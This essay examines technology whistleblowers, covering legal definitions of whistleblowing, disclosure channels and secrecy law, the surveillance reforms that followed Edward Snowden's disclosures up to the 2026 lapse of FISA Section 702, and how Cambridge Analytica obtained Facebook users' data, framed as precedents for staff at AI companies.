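# Technology whistleblowers from Snowden to Haugen, and what their cases mean for people inside AI companies

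## What is a technology whistleblower, and how can we tell what a disclosure changed?

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Technology whistleblowers come from organisations that build or run digital systems, such as intelligence agencies, social media companies and data firms. Four of them became widely known between 2013 and 2021. Edward Snowden gave journalists secret records of US surveillance. Christopher Wylie described how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen, who both worked at Facebook, disclosed what the company knew about political manipulation on its platform and harm to its users. Their cases now serve as precedents for staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

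| Whistleblower | Employer | Material | Channel | First publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the US National Security Agency | Classified documents on surveillance programs | Press | The Guardian, June 2013 |
| Christopher Wylie, 2018 | Cambridge Analytica and its parent group, until 2014 | Documents and testimony on the harvesting of Facebook profiles | Press, then legislators | The Observer (the Guardian's Sunday sister paper) and The New York Times, March 2018 |
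| Sophie Zhang, 2020–21 | Facebook | Farewell memo and records on fake political activity | Internal, then press | BuzzFeed News, September 2020; The Guardian, with Zhang's cooperation, April 2021 |
| Frances Haugen, 2021 | Facebook | Internal research and company documents | Securities regulator, Congress and press | The Wall Street Journal, September 2021 |

### Whistleblowing, leaking and speaking out

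Legal definitions of whistleblowing differ mainly in what the information must be about. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as proof, and breaches that are very likely to happen as well as past ones. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation from a human rights body with a wider membership than the EU, more broadly covers any "threat or harm to the public interest", whether or not anyone has broken a law. This difference matters in technology because a product can be lawful but dangerous. An engineer who warns about such a product is a whistleblower under the Council of Europe's definition but may get no protection under the EU's.

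Both texts protect people who turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds for believing what they reported. Neither requires a pure motive. US law has no single definition of a whistleblower, as a commentary on ClearanceJobs, a site for people with US security clearances, points out. The commentary argues that Snowden was not one, because real whistleblowers do not seek refuge in a rival power's capital and good intentions have never been the legal test. This has some force as an argument about legal protection, since Snowden went to journalists instead of the official recipients named in US statutes. It is weaker as an argument about whether the word applies to him, because where he ended up may affect how people judge him but has no bearing on whether the documents revealed wrongdoing.

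Leaking differs from whistleblowing, though the two overlap. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen defines a leak as a targeted disclosure to a member of the media, made outside any formal process by a government insider who expects to stay anonymous. The information must be something that law, policy or convention generally forbids the insider to release, but it need not concern wrongdoing. Officials leak to test a policy or damage a rival, sometimes with a superior's quiet approval. Pozen coined "pleak" for disclosures that fall between an unauthorised leak and an authorised plant.

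It seems better to let "leak" describe the manner of a disclosure and "whistleblowing" its subject and recipient, so that one act can be both, than to separate the two by whether the source is named. The political theorist Rahul Sagar separates them by name. The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013) summarises his view as treating whistleblowing as the public version of leaking. Sagar's reason, given in *Secrets and Leaks*, is that fear of retaliation usually pushes officials into anonymity, and the public then struggles to tell a warning from a partisan manoeuvre. The worry is sound, but the distinction is too sharp for the cases in the table. Snowden and Haugen both began as unnamed sources and identified themselves later, and it would be odd to say that they became whistleblowers only when they did so.

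Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or other harm done to someone for making a disclosure. The EU's whistleblower directive lists fifteen examples, including bad references, industry blacklists, damage to a person's reputation on social media and psychiatric referrals. It is hard to prove in court that a disclosure caused the harm, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. The directive therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did.

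Anonymity is a less reliable defence against all this than it looks. In *Anonymity*, Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, notes that US whistleblower laws require employees to show that their employer knew about the disclosure, so a source who stays hidden may be unable to prove retaliation. Managers can often work out who the source was because the person complained internally first or because only a few people knew the facts. Anonymity also weakens the message. The Council of Europe observes that recipients tend to treat anonymous allegations as malicious or less credible, and that investigators find them harder to pursue. Named whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions and win more allies, according to research on a long-anonymous whistleblower at Norway's national lottery, described in the National Communication Association's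 *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery*.

Public resignations and open letters are easy to confuse with whistleblowing because they attract the same kind of headlines. Either may carry great weight, since it shows that people with inside knowledge are worried, but neither has to contain any facts that outsiders lacked. A resignation letter that says "the company has lost its way" is a protest. It is also a disclosure if it says that the company shipped a product that had failed the company's safety test, and gives the date. A regulator can check a fact like that, but has little to investigate if the letter only expresses alarm.

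### Four disclosure channels

A disclosure channel is the route the information takes. The Council of Europe counts three: reports within an organisation, reports to regulators and law enforcement, and disclosures to the public, including those made to journalists and members of parliament. It makes sense to count legislators separately, because they hold powers that journalists lack.

An internal report reaches the people who can stop a harmful practice the same day. It also raises the fewest secrecy problems, because the information stays within the organisation. More than 95 percent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, according to Gold, who draws on a 2012 report by the Ethics Resource Center. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who covered Snowden's documents for the Guardian says that whistleblowers start with informal complaints,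 usually more than one, then try an official channel, and go to the media only as a last resort. The internal route fails when the managers who receive the complaint caused the problem or profit from it. EU law tries to reduce that risk. Companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge each report within seven days, give feedback within three months and appoint an impartial person to follow up, but they can meet every deadline and still reject the complaint.

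Regulators can demand a company's records, check an insider's account against them and impose penalties, all without revealing the company's secrets to its competitors. The law professor Sonia Katyal notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US agencies already protect such secrets routinely, with the Food and Drug Administration keeping manufacturing methods confidential and the Securities and Exchange Commission protecting business information. But regulators can enforce only the rules within their mandate, and a new technology may present several dangers that no rule covers.

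A legislature can deal with that situation by writing the missing rule. Its committees can also summon executives and question them in public. A disclosure to legislators can start in private. For example, US intelligence staff may take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. But legislators work slowly and often along party lines, and they seldom decide individual cases. Sagar is sceptical of them as overseers of secret agencies because they often lack the information to challenge the executive branch's claims about secrecy, and so defer to it.

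The press reaches the public all at once, including the people harmed and other insiders who can confirm the story. It is sometimes the only route left when the responsible authorities took part in the wrongdoing or ignored earlier reports. But journalists cannot compel anyone to do anything, and nobody can take back what they publish.

The law also gives people who take this route the least protection. Under the European Union directive, a person who goes public normally has to show that an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time. There are exceptions if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. In the United States, the government has wide authority to prosecute an employee who leaks classified information, but very little to stop or punish the journalist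 who publishes it, a difference Pozen calls the "source/distributor divide."

### Three kinds of secrecy

An insider's risk depends heavily on which secrecy rules cover the material. Three kinds of rules matter here, and a single document can fall under more than one.

Classified information is information that officials have marked secret because they judge its release could damage national security. The main US statute is the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to pass information relating to the national defence to people without authority to receive it. Courts read "national defence" broadly and use the government's classification markings as a guide. According to Pozen, no court had ever accepted the defence that officials should not have classified the material. Government staff also sign secrecy agreements, which courts enforce with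 orders and financial penalties. An agency that suspects an employee of leaking can withdraw the person's security clearance with almost no review by a judge.

A trade secret is business information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Source code is a typical example. The owner can sue someone who takes or reveals it. Katyal points out that outsiders cannot judge whether information qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, a paradox that lets companies simply assert that it does.

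A confidentiality contract covers whatever its terms specify, which may include facts that are merely embarrassing. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to share information. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company, can silence even someone who relies only on public facts. A company can seek damages or a court order to enforce such a promise. Wylie took this risk in 2018, and Katyal counts him among the first, and few, technology whistleblowers to do so.

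Breaking the first kind of secrecy can lead to prison because the law treats the whole country as the injured party. Congress decided that revealing defence information could help a foreign power, and made it a crime. When someone reveals a trade secret or breaks a contract, the injured party is usually a business, and courts usually respond by compensating it for its loss and ordering the disclosure to stop. The liability is mostly rather than entirely civil because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. But the ordinary commercial offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which fits an employee who sells a design to a competitor much better than one who takes a safety report to a regulator.

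The exceptions for whistleblowers follow the same division. The EU directive protects whistleblowers who meet its conditions from claims over trade secrets and breach of confidence, but it does not change the law on classified information. US trade secret law grants immunity to people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to a government official or a lawyer. A whistleblower can therefore lawfully give company documents to a fairly wide range of recipients, but classified documents to only a few.

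Prison is still the maximum penalty, but it is far from the usual outcome. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the ninety-six years to 2013, eight of them under President Obama, and argued that the executive tolerates most leaks because its own officials find them useful. This offers insiders limited comfort, because officials choose which leaks to tolerate, and Snowden's disclosures were of no obvious use to them.

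### Three tests of influence

Some of the reforms that follow a famous disclosure would have happened anyway, but people tend to credit the whistleblower with all of them. Three tests help to identify which reforms the disclosure caused.

The first test is whether the change came after the disclosure. This should be measured from when the decision-makers learnt of the material, which may be some days before publication, since a company can change course as soon as a reporter asks it for comment. The second is whether a documented mechanism links the two, such as a court ruling that relies on a published record or a regulator's order that cites it. The third is whether the change was already under way. If a reform passes only the timing test, we can say only that it followed the disclosure. If it was already under way but has a documented link to the disclosure, the whistleblower may have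 sped it up or altered its final shape. It is fair to say that a disclosure caused a change only when there is a documented link and no sign that the change was coming anyway.

Suppose an engineer at a home security camera company gives a newspaper memos in March showing that staff can watch customers' video without permission. In May the privacy regulator, which had shown no earlier interest in the company, opens an investigation and cites the memos in its notice. The disclosure caused that investigation. In July the company encrypts all video by default, but the disclosure didn't cause that change, because a product schedule from the previous autumn already listed July as the launch date. In November parliament passes a privacy bill that had spent two years in committee. The engineer deserves credit only for one clause of the bill, which restricts staff access to recordings and which the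 committee added after a hearing on the memos.

These tests are harder to apply to real cases, because the evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. A politician may cite a well-known whistleblower in support of a bill that would have passed anyway, so an amended bill or a changed vote is better evidence than a speech. Companies have the opposite incentive and tend to say they had already planned a change, which is credible when a document from before the disclosure supports it. The tests also miss some effects, because a disclosure can change what the public expects of a company, or make the next insider more willing to speak, without leaving a record that connects it to a later decision.

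## What did Edward Snowden reveal, and which surveillance reforms followed?

Edward Snowden was a 29-year-old contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii when he copied the documents that the Guardian and The Washington Post began to publish in June 2013. They described dozens of surveillance programs, but most of the legal changes since then concern two: the collection of most Americans' phone records, and the collection of emails and other messages from US internet companies. Congress ended the phone program within two years, and it is fair to credit Snowden with that. Collection from internet companies grew. The law authorizing it did not lapse until June 2026, mainly for reasons other than his disclosures, and the NSA is still collecting under a court approval granted before the lapse.

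### Phone records and internet messages

Bulk collection means gathering records about very many people without suspicion of each one. The NSA began collecting American phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. From 2006 it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on requests for national security surveillance. The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Every day, certain phone companies had to send the NSA the numbers, date, time and length of nearly every call, but not what anyone said. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch.

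Before an analyst could search the database for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable, specific grounds to suspect that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and one further round of contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would return about a million numbers.

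Collection from internet companies rested on Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. The government chooses the targets, who must be non-Americans reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The surveillance court reviews the government's written procedures for choosing targets and handling the results, rather than each target, and can approve a program for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

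In the part of the program known as PRISM, the government gives a company such as Google or Microsoft an identifier, typically an email address, and the company must hand over the messages sent to and from it. The NSA described this on a leaked slide as collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies. Reporters initially took this to mean that the agency could take data from the servers itself. The companies denied it, and later official accounts support their denial.

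The NSA also receives the messages Americans exchange with its targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics see these searches as a way around the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and they have been the main subject of dispute in Congress ever since.

### What Congress knew

On March 12, 2013, less than three months before the first article, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and later gave his office a chance to correct the answer, which it did not take. After the disclosures, Clapper first called this the "least untruthful" answer he could have given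 in public. He then wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the answer was clearly wrong and that he had not been thinking of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that he had the phone program in mind and the second that he did not. In his defence, an honest yes would have exposed a classified program, and Wyden already knew the answer from secret briefings, but Clapper could have declined to answer in public.

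Congress's intelligence committees knew about the phone program, and the government prepared classified papers about it for other members to read before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. In 2011, however, the House committee did not share the paper with the whole chamber. Voters could not have known that officials read a law about relevant records as permission to collect everyone's phone records. Senators Wyden and Mark Udall warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining the interpretation. The oversight board later concluded that the government should have said openly, when Congress was considering renewal, that it meant to use Section 215 for bulk collection.

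### How the phone program ended

President Obama appointed a review group of five advisers in August 2013, including Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013) described the disclosures as the immediate backdrop to the group's work. It recommended that Congress stop the government from storing phone records and leave them with the phone companies or another private body, where agencies could search them when national security required it.

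The group judged the program "not essential to preventing attacks", as Ross (2013) reported for ABC News. The top four members of the House and Senate intelligence committees strongly disagreed with the recommendations. Within days, Morell himself wrote in The Washington Post that the program would probably have prevented the September 11 attacks had it existed at the time. *A Critique of the Recommendations*, published by the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish think tank, treats this as a contradiction of the group's finding. The two claims can both be true, since a program that has stopped no attacks so far may still stop one later.

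It is less clear that the events of 2001 support Morell. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, had phoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and a database of call records could have shown that he was in the United States. But the CIA had known for more than a year that he held a US visa and did not tell the FBI in time. The agencies might have learned this without the database if they had better shared the information they already had.

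The oversight board examined the program's usefulness most closely, using classified briefings and documents. It did not find "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, it mostly provided more leads about existing suspects or showed that a foreign plot had no U.S. connection.

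The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the whole country's phone records could not all be relevant to an investigation and the statute allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. However, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recalled in a later report that it had found no deliberate abuse, and that two of its five members had opposed ending the programme before an adequate alternative was in place.

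Snowden's disclosures clearly caused the board's phone study, which thirteen senators requested a week after the first article. The link to the board's work on Section 702 is less clear, because its members had made the 2008 law a priority before June 2013. The disclosures also led to the release of official information. In August 2013 a judge of the surveillance court wrote its first opinion explaining why bulk collection of phone records was lawful, seven years after the court had first approved the practice. The board observed that nearly everything the government released in those months concerned programs that had already leaked.

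In January 2014, after meeting the board, Obama required court approval for each search of the phone records and limited analysts to tracing two rounds of contacts from the number searched, down from three. The program ended only after a lawsuit and an act of Congress.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawsuit, ACLU v. Clapper, depended on a leaked document. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs, among them Amnesty International, could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. This made secret surveillance very hard to challenge. But the first document that the Guardian published was a court order to Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had collected its call records. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised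 bulk collection. The judges left the constitutional question open and did not order the program to stop, because Congress was about to vote.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015, a day after Section 215 expired. The act revived the section, banned its use for bulk collection and left call records with the phone companies. Once the court approved a specific number, the NSA could obtain the records connected to it, up to two rounds of contacts away. The act also allowed the court, which had usually heard only the government, to hear outside lawyers in important cases. Both the review group and the oversight board had called for someone to oppose the government in court. The act also required the release of the court's significant opinions in some form.

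Snowden has a better claim to this reform than to any other. Congress had renewed Section 215 twice without restricting bulk collection, and the record connects the leaked order to the reviews, the court ruling and the new law. The Associated Press reported in March 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to drop the program before the leak because they thought it cost more than it was worth, but their proposal had not reached the agency's director. Even if the NSA had dropped the program to save money, it could have secretly started it again. Snowden therefore deserves credit for the legal ban, though he may not deserve all the credit for the program's end.

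The replacement worked badly. The NSA received 151 million call records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, including duplicates, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. *The history and future of mass metadata surveillance*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts this at roughly 484,000 numbers per target, a figure inflated by robocalls. Setzer (2020) noted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that 15 intelligence reports cited the records. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it did not have from other sources, and one led to an investigation. The program cost more than $100 million over three years. Phone companies also sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and the errors recurred after attempts to fix them.

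The agency suspended the replacement in early 2019 because of these problems. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020. An attempt to revive it failed that spring after President Trump, angry about FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. Snowden's disclosures years earlier had little to do with the suspension or the lapse.

United States v. Moalin, decided in September 2020, had a closer connection. The program's one supposed success was the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, for sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials cited the case when they defended the program in 2013, which is how Moalin's lawyers learnt that the NSA had used his phone records. A federal appeals court in California held that the collection had broken the law and might have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions because the records had not tainted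 the evidence at trial, and added that the classified file contradicted any public impression that they had mattered more. By then the program had been over for nearly five years. The ruling's main practical effect is that prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance.

### European courts and encryption

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could obtain it. He based the complaint on the PRISM disclosures. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. In July 2020, at a later stage of the same dispute, the court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because it found that Section 702 was not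 limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy in American courts.

A 2015 white paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, countered that PRISM is a reasonable and lawful response to changing technology. The 2015 judgment faulted the European Commission for approving Safe Harbour without establishing that US law gave adequate protection, so it did not really settle that question. The 2020 judgment did examine Section 702 itself.

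Snowden's disclosures led to the first ruling, which led to the second. The two court victories brought Europeans modest gains. President Biden created a special review court for their complaints in 2022, and the Commission approved a third arrangement the following year, but non-Americans abroad remained lawful targets under Section 702.

Technology companies responded faster than courts did. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Google had already begun to encrypt those links and hurried to finish, and Yahoo announced within weeks that it would do the same. In 2016 WhatsApp completed end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Clapper said that year that the disclosures had brought the spread of commercial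 encryption forward by seven years. Nobody can check the figure, but he meant it as a complaint and had no reason to flatter Snowden. The disclosures sped up a change that had already begun. Gmail, for instance, had encrypted its users' connections by default since 2010.

Snowden's disclosures may still have limited surveillance more through encryption than through any statute. A company that holds only scrambled text cannot give the government readable messages, whatever the law requires, as the privacy site anoni.net explains in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). It can still hand over account details, connection records, and any cloud backup it has the key to.

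### Section 702 after Snowden

The oversight board's view of Section 702 was almost the opposite of its view of the phone program. In July 2014 it reported that the core of the Section 702 program was lawful and had helped the government discover terrorist plots. This largely explains why Congress renewed the law in January 2018 and again in April 2024. Public attention had also faded. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes the 2013 disclosures as probably the last time surveillance powers were part of mainstream discussion.

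The government counted about 89,000 Section 702 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. It says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warns that losing it would increase the risk to American forces (Senate Republican Leader, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*). Much of the evidence for these claims is secret, but unlike the phone program, Section 702 has had the support of the independent body that examined it.

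A warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages is harder to judge. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sets out the case against one. The government already holds the messages lawfully, so an FBI agent who reads them is like one who looks up a suspect's tax return. The surveillance court has also held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The tax comparison is imperfect, because taxpayers know their returns are going to the government, while someone who emails a cousin abroad does not expect the FBI to read it.

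In 2025 a federal court in New York became the first to require a warrant for some of these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the case as on appeal. Agron Hasbajrami had pleaded guilty before he learnt in 2014 that prosecutors had evidence from Section 702. The Justice Department began telling defendants about such evidence only in late 2013, after Snowden's disclosures had put its practice under scrutiny.

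A proposal to add a warrant rule to the 2024 renewal failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Supporters of the law point to the reforms that passed, which House Intelligence Committee Democrats count at more than 50, and the act made the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches compulsory. The FBI's searches for Americans' data had already begun to fall before the renewal, and they dropped from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), who directs a national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the bureau had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. She also objected that the law greatly widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help.

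Snowden contributed indirectly to the 2024 reforms. Members of Congress were reacting mainly to improper FBI searches, including searches for protesters and political donors. But they and the public knew about those searches partly because the government had released the surveillance court's opinions, a practice that began after Snowden's disclosures and became a legal requirement in 2015.

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. The House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one President Trump had demanded, and Congress extended the law only until April 30, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. Congress then added 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favor, according to Michigan Public (2026). A further extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, failed in the House on June 11 by 198 votes to 218, and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Thomas Massie,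 one of 19 Republicans who voted against the extension, demanded a warrant requirement, according to DeCamp (2026) in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*.

Massie's objection is part of the argument that Snowden brought to public notice, but the deciding votes had more to do with Trump. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Democratic support for the law collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to run the office of the director of national intelligence temporarily. Fox News' *SEE IT* reported that Trump had also said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to a voter identification bill. The lapse came thirteen years after Snowden's disclosures, and it would be a stretch to say that they caused it.

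Collection has continued despite the lapse. Lawmakers say the surveillance court gave its yearly approval in March 2026, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027. Companies must comply until then. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

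Three senior officials, including the attorney general, asked Congress in November to restore the law. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office, but negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act in 2026 because he expects "a very different 702" next year. Wyden is still pressing for reforms first, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them.

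### Snowden's legal position

None of these reforms has helped Snowden in court. Federal prosecutors charged him in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act.

The law would have given Snowden little protection even if he had stayed within official channels. The 1998 statute behind the "urgent concern" route to Congress covered contractors but gave them no remedy if their employer retaliated. Obama's 2012 directive for intelligence whistleblowers protected agency employees from dismissal, but not contractors. Congress closed much of this gap in January 2018, in the same act that renewed Section 702. None of these measures would have protected him for giving classified documents to a newspaper.

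The Espionage Act also has no public-interest defence, so the jury does not weigh the harm of a disclosure against its value to the public. Judges therefore tend to exclude evidence about motive. At Daniel Ellsberg's 1973 trial, the judge stopped him from explaining why he had copied the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, which he had given to the press. Snowden would need the judge's permission to tell a jury that courts later found the phone program unlawful, and that finding would not be a defence. He has said he would return to the United States for a trial in which he could make that argument.

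Officials have a serious reason to resist a broad defence. It would invite each of the millions of people with security clearances to decide which secrets to publish, and a jury could correct mistakes only after the damage was done. A defence limited to revealing illegal conduct would address much of that worry. It would probably cover the order to Verizon, but it would not cover most of what Snowden took, which concerned spying on foreigners that is legal under US law.

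Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and on to Moscow in June, after the United States revoked his passport. He spent more than a month in the airport before Russia granted him asylum, and he became a Russian citizen in 2022. The Justice Department sued him for publishing his 2019 memoir without the review his secrecy agreements required, and won a judgment of about $5 million.

Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors before he went to journalists, and that some of them shared his alarm. The NSA says it found no sign of this. In May 2014 it released a single email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. The question was about a training course, and the email contained no complaint about surveillance. Records that VICE News obtained in 2016 showed he had more contact with NSA compliance staff than the agency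 had disclosed, but they contained no formal complaint either. Spoken remarks to colleagues leave no record, so his claim remains unproven.

A formal complaint would probably have failed. The court had approved the phone program and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an inspector general could have replied that every responsible body had agreed. Snowden could have gone privately to Wyden or Udall, who shared his objections and were cleared to hear them, and there is no evidence that he tried. But they had known about the program for years and had not been able to tell the public.

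### The argument over damage

The House Intelligence Committee made the fullest public case against Snowden in a report it adopted unanimously in 2016. The committee said he removed about 1.5 million documents. Most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, it said, and many covered military and intelligence programs of interest to foreign adversaries. It described him as a disgruntled employee who began mass downloading soon after a quarrel with his managers. It also said that repairing the damage had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow.

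Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, pointed to plain factual errors in the committee's account, including its claim that Snowden had never earned a high-school equivalency certificate. Investigators could more easily tell which files Snowden had accessed than which he had kept or passed on, so the total of 1.5 million is not a count of what any journalist or foreign government received. Snowden denies cooperating with Russia and says he took no documents there. The committee blacked out most of its evidence on damage, so outsiders cannot test either account.

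Officials have differed about how much harm Snowden's leaks did. Admiral Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated because of the disclosures, but that the damage was not catastrophic. Eric Holder, the attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, but had also harmed American interests and should face trial.

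Those two judgments can both be right, because they may apply to different documents. According to the oversight board, the phone program had shown minimal value against terrorism, so exposing it can't have harmed security much, and the exposure led to a change in the law. It is much harder to defend what Snowden told the South China Morning Post in June 2013 about NSA hacking of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China. The hacking was ordinary foreign espionage. Revealing it did nothing for Americans' privacy and gave the Chinese government information it could use.

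## Why did the Cambridge Analytica disclosure shake Facebook while Sophie Zhang's did not?

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie told two newspapers how Cambridge Analytica, his former employer, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's shares lost 14 percent in a week, and the company later paid a record $5 billion penalty. Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist, showed in 2020 and 2021 that the company had known about fake accounts run for foreign governments and left them in place for months. No regulator fined Facebook for that. Both insiders gave their names and had records to support their claims. The outcomes seem to have differed mainly because Wylie's disclosure concerned American voters and rules that regulators could already enforce.

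### How a quiz reached people who never took it

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook help predict their personality. Cambridge Analytica wanted to use this finding to aim political advertising at American voters. In 2014 it turned to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university who already had a Facebook app. Facebook announced that April that it would stop letting apps collect data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps like Kogan's another year.

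*In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes what happened next. Using Cambridge Analytica's money, a survey company paid between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer a personality questionnaire and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. Half of them refused access at first, so the team added a promise not to download names or anything else that could identify them. The promise was false because the app took each user's Facebook ID, which can be used to find their profile. It also took their friends' names, birth dates, genders, locations and likes, though the friends had never seen the questionnaire.

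Kogan compared the quiz-takers' answers with their likes and built a model to estimate personality from likes alone. He applied it to the quiz-takers' friends, generally trusting the result only if a person had liked at least ten pages. He and the firm then matched the profiles to voter records by name, birth date and location. A campaign database could therefore include the home address and neuroticism score of a voter who had never heard of the quiz.

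The published totals differ because they measure different things. The FTC put the number of friends at 50 to 65 million, or roughly 200 for each person who took the quiz. Facebook reached its figure of 87 million by counting everyone who was friends with an app user when that user gave permission (Fortune, 2018), so it is an upper limit on how many people the app could have reached. Cambridge Analytica said it had licensed data on 30 million people, and US and British regulators later arrived at about the same number for what it received.

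Facebook's rules let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan didn't need to hack anything, and he broke the rules only by selling what he collected. The FTC alleged that even users who chose the strictest sharing settings were exposed unless they also found a separate page of settings for apps. In May 2014 Facebook had refused to let Kogan keep collecting friends' data beyond the one-year grace period, because his proposal would break its terms, but it left his app running.

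### Why the 2015 report had so little effect

The Guardian reported most of this on December 11, 2015, when Cambridge Analytica was working for Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, covered it that day as a story about an unusual campaign tool. Mother Jones' *Don't Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook's Sins* (2015) called psychological profiling of Facebook users "practically old hat".

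The article had more effect inside Facebook. According to a complaint later filed by the SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day. Both soon confirmed the transfer, and Facebook told them to delete the data. More than 30 employees, including senior managers, eventually knew that Kogan had broken the rules. Facebook told neither the affected users nor its investors. In March 2017, Facebook's press office told reporters that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing.

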